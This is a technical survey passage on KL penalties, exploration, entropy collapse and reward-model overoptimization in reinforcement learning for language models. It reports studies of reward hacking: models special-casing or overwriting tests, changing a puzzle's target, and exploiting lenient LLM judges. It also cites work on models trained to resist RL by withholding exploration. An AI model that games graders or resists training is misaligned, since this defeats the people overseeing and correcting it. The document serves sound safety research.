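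A KL penalty in the reward is harder to use with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group passes, the rewards differ only by the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\beta$, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that adding the penalty before normalization changes GRPO's objective, and they report that training collapsed when they did this. They instead compute the advantage from the verifier's reward alone, then subtract the KL penalty for the current and later tokens. In their main large-model setting, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less than with a penalty in the loss.

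### "A Comedy of Estimators"

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, using RLOO advantages and five answers per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long. They tried four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 in each configuration.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
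|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped KL, per token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was stable only at $\beta = 0.1$. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term destabilized training by adding noise. The stable runs performed like runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

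They attribute the collapse of k3 in the reward to its bias and noise. A two-token example shows how bad the bias can be. Suppose the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.14 for the common token and 2.39 for the rare one, so it makes the rare token even rarer and pushes the policy further from the reference.

The configuration with k1 in the reward scored higher than the other stable one, k3 in the loss. The table shows the average relative improvement at $\beta = 0.05$. The tests outside the training domain were college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

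| Model | Mathematics | Other sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Only the Qwen results support the claim that a correct gradient helps especially outside the training domain; Llama showed the opposite pattern. Equal values of $\beta$ also don't mean equally strong penalties in the two configurations, so part of the gap may come from how strongly each one constrained the policy. A test with k3 in both the reward and the loss gives better evidence for the role of the gradient. This configuration supplies both terms and makes the gradient correct, and it beat k3 in the loss alone at the same $\beta$.

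The stable configurations also helped in asynchronous training, where samples come from outdated weights. A 4B Qwen model trained this way on the number puzzle Countdown was unstable without a penalty but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

### Later proposals

*A Comedy of Estimators* recommends putting k1 in the reward by default, and *What Broke & Why* recommends doing so until libraries correct k3. Shah and colleagues used two advantage formulas, RLOO and Dr. GRPO, and neither divides by the standard deviation, so their results don't show that the advice is safe for ordinary GRPO, which does.

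Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with Shah and colleagues about reasoning models and agents. They argue that when answers are long and rewards reliable, penalizing a token for all later divergence doesn't help, so the penalty belongs in the loss. Their main evidence is a comparison on search-based question answering with a 3B model, where WARP, an RLHF method with an answer-level penalty, averaged 10.6% and GRPO averaged 31.2%. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement, because a sum over later tokens gets noisier as answers grow.

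Zhang and Ba also fix k3 for use in the loss. They multiply it by the policy's probability for the token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value of k3 stays the same, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing second term to the gradient. Another of their estimators computes the KL exactly for the most likely tokens (32 in most runs) and estimates the rest by sampling.

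Their results give some support to the swapped divergence. With the 32-token estimator, it averaged 42.3% accuracy on the search tasks, compared with 36.4% for the intended one. The intended divergence reached that level only with an extra term that spreads out the policy's probabilities. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers both directions as deliberate choices and uses k2 in the loss for the intended one. These experiments measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so they don't test which direction better limits reward hacking.

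### The old policy and the reference policy

PPO's clipping limits movement from the old policy, and the KL penalty limits movement from the reference policy. The word "reference" can mean either policy. Lambert uses it for the old policy in one passage, and in another warns that the old log-probabilities don't necessarily come from the reference policy.

The distinction matters most when reading logs. In Lambert's example code, `approx_kl` is the k2 estimate of the KL from the old policy. With one update per batch it is zero, because the code computes it before the weights change. Even with several updates per batch, it can stay small while the model drifts far from the reference. For example, if the rate of special-casing grows from 1% to 50% by a factor of 1.2 per batch, no batch moves the policy more than 0.02 nats from the old policy, but the policy ends up 1.6 nats from the reference.

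Clipping has no effect with one update per batch, so a run that also drops the KL penalty has no explicit limit on how far the policy drifts. The drift then depends only on the learning rate, the number of updates and the reward. DAPO also has no KL penalty, but Lambert notes that it makes 16 updates per batch, so its clipping is active.

Some recipes also update the reference policy during training. Zhang and Ba replace it with a running average of the policy's weights, which keeps 99% of its old value at each update. This raised average accuracy on the search tasks from 31.2% to 34.8%. But a moving reference gradually absorbs whatever the policy has learned, including a hack, so the penalty slows the policy's drift without limiting how far it can eventually go.

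### Training without a KL penalty

Lambert observes that KL penalties became less common as the field moved from RLHF to RLVR, and that many reasoning recipes omit them. Unlike a checker that compares final answers, a learned reward model becomes unreliable on text far from its training data. Dropping the penalty also lets the policy move further from the reference policy and saves the memory and computation the reference policy would use. A 7B reference policy takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight.

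The evidence on whether the penalty helps performance is mixed. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, and training without a penalty did best on a task of predicting what programs output. But Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights, and the asynchronous Countdown runs needed one too. Preventing forgetting is a weaker reason to use the penalty, since Chen and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference to older abilities.

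For reward hacking, the main effect of dropping the KL penalty is to remove the limit on how common a rewarded hack can become. Many runs with a penalty have no useful limit either. In the three-answer example with the intended KL and $\beta = 0.001$, the exact solution gives special-casing a higher probability than the correct fix unless the reference probability of special-casing is below about $10^{-218}$. The use of a KL penalty is therefore not evidence that a run was protected against reward hacking.

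### Making KL figures comparable

A KL of 0.01 nats per token over answers of 1,000 tokens is a KL of 10 nats per answer, so two papers can report figures a thousandfold apart for the same model. If answers grow to 5,000 tokens at the same KL per token, the KL per answer rises to 50 nats. A paper therefore needs to state whether its figure is per token or per answer. It also needs to state which estimator it used, which policy the KL is measured against, and whether that policy changed during training.

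A paper also has to report $\beta$, where the penalty is applied, and the scale of the rewards so that readers can tell how strong the penalty is. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves the penalty in the loss unchanged, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward on prompts whose rewards vary little. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the penalty is a tenth as strong relative to the reward as it would be without the division.

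A clearly negative average for k1 is a warning sign, because a true KL can't be negative. It usually means the samples came from a different policy or the log-probabilities are inaccurate. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives an example from diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimate fell well below zero as the gradients grew.

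Researchers can report KL with a different estimator from the one they used in training. To compare two finished models, they can sample new answers from each, sum k1 over the tokens in each answer, and average the sums, using the same prompts and the same original reference policy for both models. This also works for models trained without a penalty, as long as the starting weights are still available.

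## Exploration: which behaviours training can find

*Exploration* means trying actions with uncertain results instead of always taking the one that looks best so far. Policy gradient methods learn only from answers the policy samples. If a solution or a hack has a probability of one in a billion, it will almost certainly never appear during training, so training can't reinforce it directly.

### Exploration in textbook RL

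The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a uniformly random action otherwise. This works in a maze with four possible moves, but in text, a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is nearly always nonsense. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten random tokens.

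*Optimism* means treating an action as promising until experience shows otherwise. In a bandit problem, a common rule picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat Q(a)$ is the action's average reward so far, $n(a)$ is how often the agent has tried it, $t$ is the total number of tries and $c$ sets the strength of the effect. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus. The rule has to try every action at least once, which is impossible when the actions are all possible answers.

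*Novelty bonuses* add reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent can count its visits to each state, but long texts almost never repeat, so nearly all of them would look equally new. Random network distillation (RND) instead trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as similar inputs recur, so it can serve as the bonus.

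Language model training mostly doesn't use these methods, because ordinary sampling from a pretrained model already gives varied and sensible attempts. Adding a novelty bonus can even make a model worse. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) added an RND bonus to DAPO on mathematics problems. Answers became more diverse, but accuracy fell slightly, and the model did worse than the base model on tests of general abilities, which the mathematics reward doesn't measure.

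Their alternative gives the bonus to a separate explorer model, and only for correct answers, because otherwise the explorer could earn reward for answers that are novel but wrong. They fine-tune a student model on up to 500 of the explorer's correct answers per round, then train it by RL without the bonus. The student solved more problems than a model trained with DAPO for four times as many steps, both on the first try and within 64 tries. With a flawed checker, though, the explorer would also earn the bonus for unusual hacks and pass them on to the student.

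### Sampling odds for a rare hack

If a hack has probability $p$ in each rollout, $G$ rollouts contain it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^G$.

| Probability of the hack | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

Special-casing in the three-answer example falls in the third row. A group of 8 rollouts usually doesn't contain it, but if the same trick works on every prompt, a batch of 32 groups contains it 92% of the time. Four groups of 64 have the same chance because both batches total 256 rollouts, so larger groups make such a hack easier to find only if they increase the total number of rollouts.

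Under GRPO, group size also affects the size of an update. An answer that is the only one in its group to pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Both effects may help explain why hacking began sooner with larger groups in Deng and colleagues' runs.

### Which loophole comes first

A hack also has to be accepted by the grader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) combine the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*, which multiplies the number of rollouts per batch by the probability that the policy produces a pattern and the probability that the grader accepts it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics, using language models as judges. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

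The model almost never wrote such things unprompted. Fourteen known patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on data that contained each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Exploitation then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, but it was also the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them.

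Exposure didn't predict what happened later. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first. Likewise, in the three-answer run, the more common correct fix took over first, and the higher-scoring special-casing took over much later.

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the base model solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on easy prompts, which it solved five to seven times. On hard prompts, an accepted hack is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy prompts. An audit that uses only easy prompts could therefore miss the conditions under which a hack spreads.

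Deng and colleagues found that the initial hack rate doesn't determine when hacking starts, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they compared different starting policies and training recipes, whereas Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where the learning rate and prompts were the same. Exposure is therefore better suited to ranking the known hacks in one planned run than to ranking different runs. It also can't cover hacks that nobody has thought to look for.

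### Temperature, prompts and training text

Sampling divides the logits by the *temperature* $T$ before the softmax, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each answer in the three-answer example is a single token, special-casing has a probability of 0.06% at $T = 0.6$, 1% at $T = 1$ and 3.7% at $T = 1.5$. A group of 64 samples then contains at least one special-cased answer 4%, 47% and 91% of the time, respectively. Training often samples at $T = 1$ and evaluations at $T = 0.6$, so an audit at the evaluation temperature can miss hacks that training will find. Very high temperatures make errors more likely at every token, which limits their use for exploration.

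Once a hack is the most likely answer, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a version of the Countdown puzzle where the model can either solve the problem or tamper with the files that define and check it. One trained model hacked in 85.0% of answers at temperature 1 and in 96.3% at temperature 0. For another, the rates were 60.0% and 60.7%.

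A prompt that mentions a hack could also change how often the model tries it. If the mention raises the probability of special-casing from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of 8 samples contains at least one case rises from 7.7% to 83%. Even a warning against a hack describes it, so it is worth sampling with and without the warning before training.

Text that a model saw earlier in training also affects which behaviours RL finds. Of eight off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by RL alone, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model. Hacks made up 1.2% of these answers and got through the quality filter because they passed the tests. During the RL that followed, two of the larger models reached hack rates of 80–90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

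The examples also affected which hack the models found. A model trained on them overwrote the test, while one trained with RL alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A fine-tuning set that looks clean can therefore determine the result of an RL experiment.

Pretraining text could have the same influence. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a way to test this. The method continues pretraining on 46,695 synthetic documents written around chosen facts, then instruction-tunes the model on data filtered to exclude hack-related terms, and then starts RL on coding. The filter keeps the instruction data from being a second source of hacks.

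*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can also train models to resist RL by holding back exploration, which makes training less likely to find a behaviour.

### Why policy gradients lower entropy

Entropy usually falls during RL, and researchers call a steep fall *entropy collapse*. Raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the distribution, while raising that of an unlikely one spreads it out. For a small step of size $\eta$ on separate logits, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the change in entropy as

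$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a\big)$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$, $A_a$ is its advantage and the covariance is over actions sampled from the policy. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have positive advantages. As Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this is what happens when the base model's preferences already match the reward. Making several updates per batch amplifies the fall.

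In the three-answer example, the broken fix is the most likely answer at the start, so the covariance is −0.076 and entropy at first rises from its initial 0.55 nats. By update 10 the correct fix is dominant and the covariance is +0.032. Entropy falls to 0.04 nats at update 230, then climbs to 0.72 at update 875, when the correct fix and special-casing are equally common. It falls again as special-casing becomes dominant. Low entropy therefore does not show which behaviour is dominant, and a late rise can mark the switch from one to another.

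The token-level entropy in training logs doesn't show whether a model has lost variety in its wording or in its ideas. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *BODHI* by collecting about 20,000 correct answers to 235 competition problems and merging steps with the same meaning into trees. They then measured how evenly a model divides its preference between two possible next steps.

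Models trained with RLVR favoured some steps over others more strongly than models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers did, even when the steps expressed different ideas, so their reasoning was less diverse. But it was also more reliable, as they followed the rules of mazes better and recovered better from distracting steps.

### Keeping entropy up

The classic remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the objective. It does little to prevent hacks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best policy in the three-answer example special-cases the tests 71% of the time, compared with 8% under a KL penalty of the same weight. The difference arises because the bonus does not depend on how rare special-casing was in the reference policy.

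Other methods change the policy update. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster. Petrenko and colleagues adjust either the advantages or the clipping limits during training to hold entropy near a target. In their experiments, runs that kept entropy higher throughout training reached higher test accuracy, though this is partly a correlation across different algorithms.

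They also found an accidental cause of collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing PPO's ratio, which makes the ratio too large on average. Updates that raise a token's probability are then clipped too early and updates that lower it too late, the reverse of DAPO's change. Computing the ratio in full precision fixes this. Two runs with the same nominal settings can therefore lose entropy at different speeds if their rounding differs.

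*Evolution strategies* explore by changing the weights instead of the tokens. They add random noise to copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights toward the copies that scored well. Ba and colleagues found that this method kept entropy largely stable but improved first-try accuracy less than GRPO did.

Remedies that keep rare answers available also keep rare hacks available. Researchers who compare hack rates with and without such a remedy should therefore also report how it changed the rate of honest solutions.

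### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. For a problem with success probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers usually draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and use the unbiased estimate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is a rough measure of which problems a model can solve at all. Training can move them in opposite directions, as in this example with two problems:

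| | Success on A | Success on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. RL-trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their base models overtook them at large $k$. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' lead, since one base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved.

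Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still had higher pass@$k$ at large $k$. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the base model's entropy, didn't close the gap. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so a penalty for diverging from the reference policy doesn't necessarily preserve what that policy can solve. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers had higher pass@$k$ than its base model at both small and large $k$.

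Punjwani and Goldblum cite two replies. One found that prolonged RL expands the set of solvable problems, and the other found that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Combining skills can make a solution common even if the policy almost never sampled it before. If a solution needs two independent steps that each have a probability of 1%, the policy samples it once in 10,000 tries on average. If training on other problems raises the probability of each step to 50%, the solution appears in a quarter of tries. The same could happen with a hack that needs several steps.

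Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 hides real gains. Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates only make wrong answers less likely, so the result shows that doing this can uncover solutions the policy hasn't yet sampled.

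Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, recommends nearly the opposite. Zhou traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where updates on other prompts can make a correct answer disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou's remedy applies GRPO only to prompts with at least one success in eight base-model samples, and holds the policy close to the base model on the rest. Across three training seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. Both remedies help, so neither result shows which explanation is right.

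*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) takes the middle position that learning on hard problems can expand the set of problems a model solves, but forgetting how to solve easy ones can hide that gain. Two studies of models' internals reach opposite conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in RL but had one by the end. This is evidence that the model changed internally, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve the same problems.

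In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that simple probes detected reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. In their run, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RLVR. The high initial pass@256 supports that for most problems, but researchers who think RLVR expands what a model can do would count the further rise as expansion.

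*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on three model families by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. Because the teacher supplies new information, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' result on fine-tuning and doesn't show that RLVR alone would raise both scores.

Common RL recipes often reduce the number of problems a model can solve in a few hundred tries, but this doesn't show that RL can't add new abilities. Replies to this evidence show that some problems go from no successes in 256 tries to at least one after training. The base model might still have been able to solve them, because a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per try has no successes in 256 tries 77% of the time.

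For reward hacking, it is useful to compare a hack's probability per rollout with the number of rollouts in the whole run. A run of 300 batches with 256 rollouts each has 76,800 rollouts in total. A hack with a fixed probability of one in a million per rollout would have about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in that run, even though an audit of 256 samples would almost certainly miss it.

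## How optimization turns errors in the reward into reward hacking

Once a hack appears in a rollout, training makes it more common only if the proxy reward for it is too high. Almost every proxy reward is too high for some behavior, so a definition of reward hacking has to specify which errors count.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing $J$ for expected reward, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

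$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Training that changes the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases proxy reward and decreases true reward. In the three-answer example, this happens when training changes the reference policy to one that always special-cases the tests.

Almost every useful proxy is hackable under this definition. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy and true rewards never rank two sets in opposite orders. But a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot does better on the proxy and worse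 on the true reward, so the pair of rewards becomes hackable once random choices are allowed.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can use any action probabilities, as a language model can, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach. A hackable reward therefore doesn't always lead to hacking.

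*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a language model would be the reference policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In the three-answer example the correlation is 0.93, so the proxy looks good. A policy that always special-cases the tests has a true reward of 0, which is below the reference policy's 0.20, so it counts as reward hacking. The KL-regularized target at $\beta = 0.2$ special-cases the tests in 37% of its answers, but it doesn't count as reward hacking because its true reward is 0.61. A study that counts hacked answers can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from a study that uses this definition.

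Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With $r$ for the correlation, $\sigma$ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy and $\Delta J$ for the gain over that policy,

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1$$

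The sum is the version for single answers. For the targets at $\beta = 0.5$, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound guarantees true rewards of at least 0.52, 0.59 and 0.12. The actual values are 0.60, 0.61 and 0.12.

Using the bound requires estimating $r$ from reference answers, and a small sample may contain no special-casing. The true and proxy rewards then agree on every sampled answer, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the bound wrongly implies that true reward will rise as fast as proxy reward.

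### Related terms

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several terms as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. The differences between these terms matter when reading experiments.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gaining proxy reward without gaining true reward | A boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and ignores the course |
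| Overoptimization | True reward falls as optimization of the proxy continues | Answers keep growing after extra length has stopped helping |
| Specification gaming | Meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose, with or without RL | An evolved circuit picks up radio signals from nearby computers and never builds its own oscillator |
| Reward tampering | Interfering with the process that produces the reward | A coding agent rewrites the tests that grade it |

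Researchers can measure overoptimization from a curve without identifying any trick. The line between tampering and other reward hacking is less clear. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward can forbid tampering if the state includes the effects of tampering. For example, a coding agent's state includes the test files, so a designer can penalize edits to them like any other action.

### Best-of-n sampling

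A proxy can cause overoptimization even when no weights change. For example, *best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

To find its KL divergence from the reference policy, let $u$ be the share of reference answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for reference answers and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$. The KL is the average logarithm of that density, and the average of $\log u$ under best-of-n is $-1/n$, so

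$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With ties, the true KL is smaller and the formula is an upper bound. The table applies best-of-n to the three-answer example.

| $n$ | KL formula (nats) | Correct fix | Special-casing | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
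| 64 | 3.17 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.46 |

The true reward peaks at $n = 14$ and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Because many answers tie, the exact KL at $n = 16$ is only 1.50 nats. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so special-casing would spread just as fast if it scored 1.001 instead of 1.5. The KL-regularized target also depends on how much higher special-casing scores than other answers.

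### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO.

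With $d$ for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The constant $b$ controls the eventual decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

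The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a = 1$, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 nats when $b = 0.5$ and 20 nats when $b = 0.4$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ in the RL fits and about the same $a$, so a moderately better reward model lets the policy move much further before true reward falls. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. True reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

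Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty. At a given KL, adding one raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would. The exact targets in the three-answer example show how the proxy reward can rise without the gold reward, since their extra proxy reward at a given distance comes from special-casing. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

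RL also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization when the methods differ. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, and RL reaches a higher peak.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline in true reward. If the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They also note that their setup uses a model in place of human labelers, so it leaves out cases where human labels don't reflect what people want.

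The same RL formula fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows this using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. In its experiments, adding a length correction to the objective didn't eliminate overoptimization, so longer answers were not the only cause.

### How much optimization the preference data supports

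Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference and training uses $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

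$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller limit wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one adds risk without raising the maximum gain.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy without label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit.

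The theory bounds how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't explain why true reward falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so optimizing it never lowers the expected true reward. The experiments also involved no RL training. They selected or reweighted 8,192 reference answers per prompt, so they miss any hack too rare to appear among those answers.

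### When a KL penalty fails completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors include a few enormous ones. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose a hack has a proxy reward of $t$ but no true value, and other answers have an average proxy reward of 0. A policy that uses the hack in a fraction $1/t$ of its answers raises its average proxy reward by about 1. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the reference policy for a heavy tail, where the reference policy produces the hack with probability $t^{-3}$, and for an exponential tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

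| Score of the hack | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to reach a given average proxy reward shrinks toward zero as the hack becomes more extreme. A policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while its true reward stays near the starting level. The heavy tail also makes the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy infinite, so the exact KL-regularized target doesn't exist for any $\beta$.

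The argument depends on the reward model having a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores of ordinary generated answers looked close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although no search can cover every sequence. Bounded rewards, such as passing or failing tests, rule out this problem.

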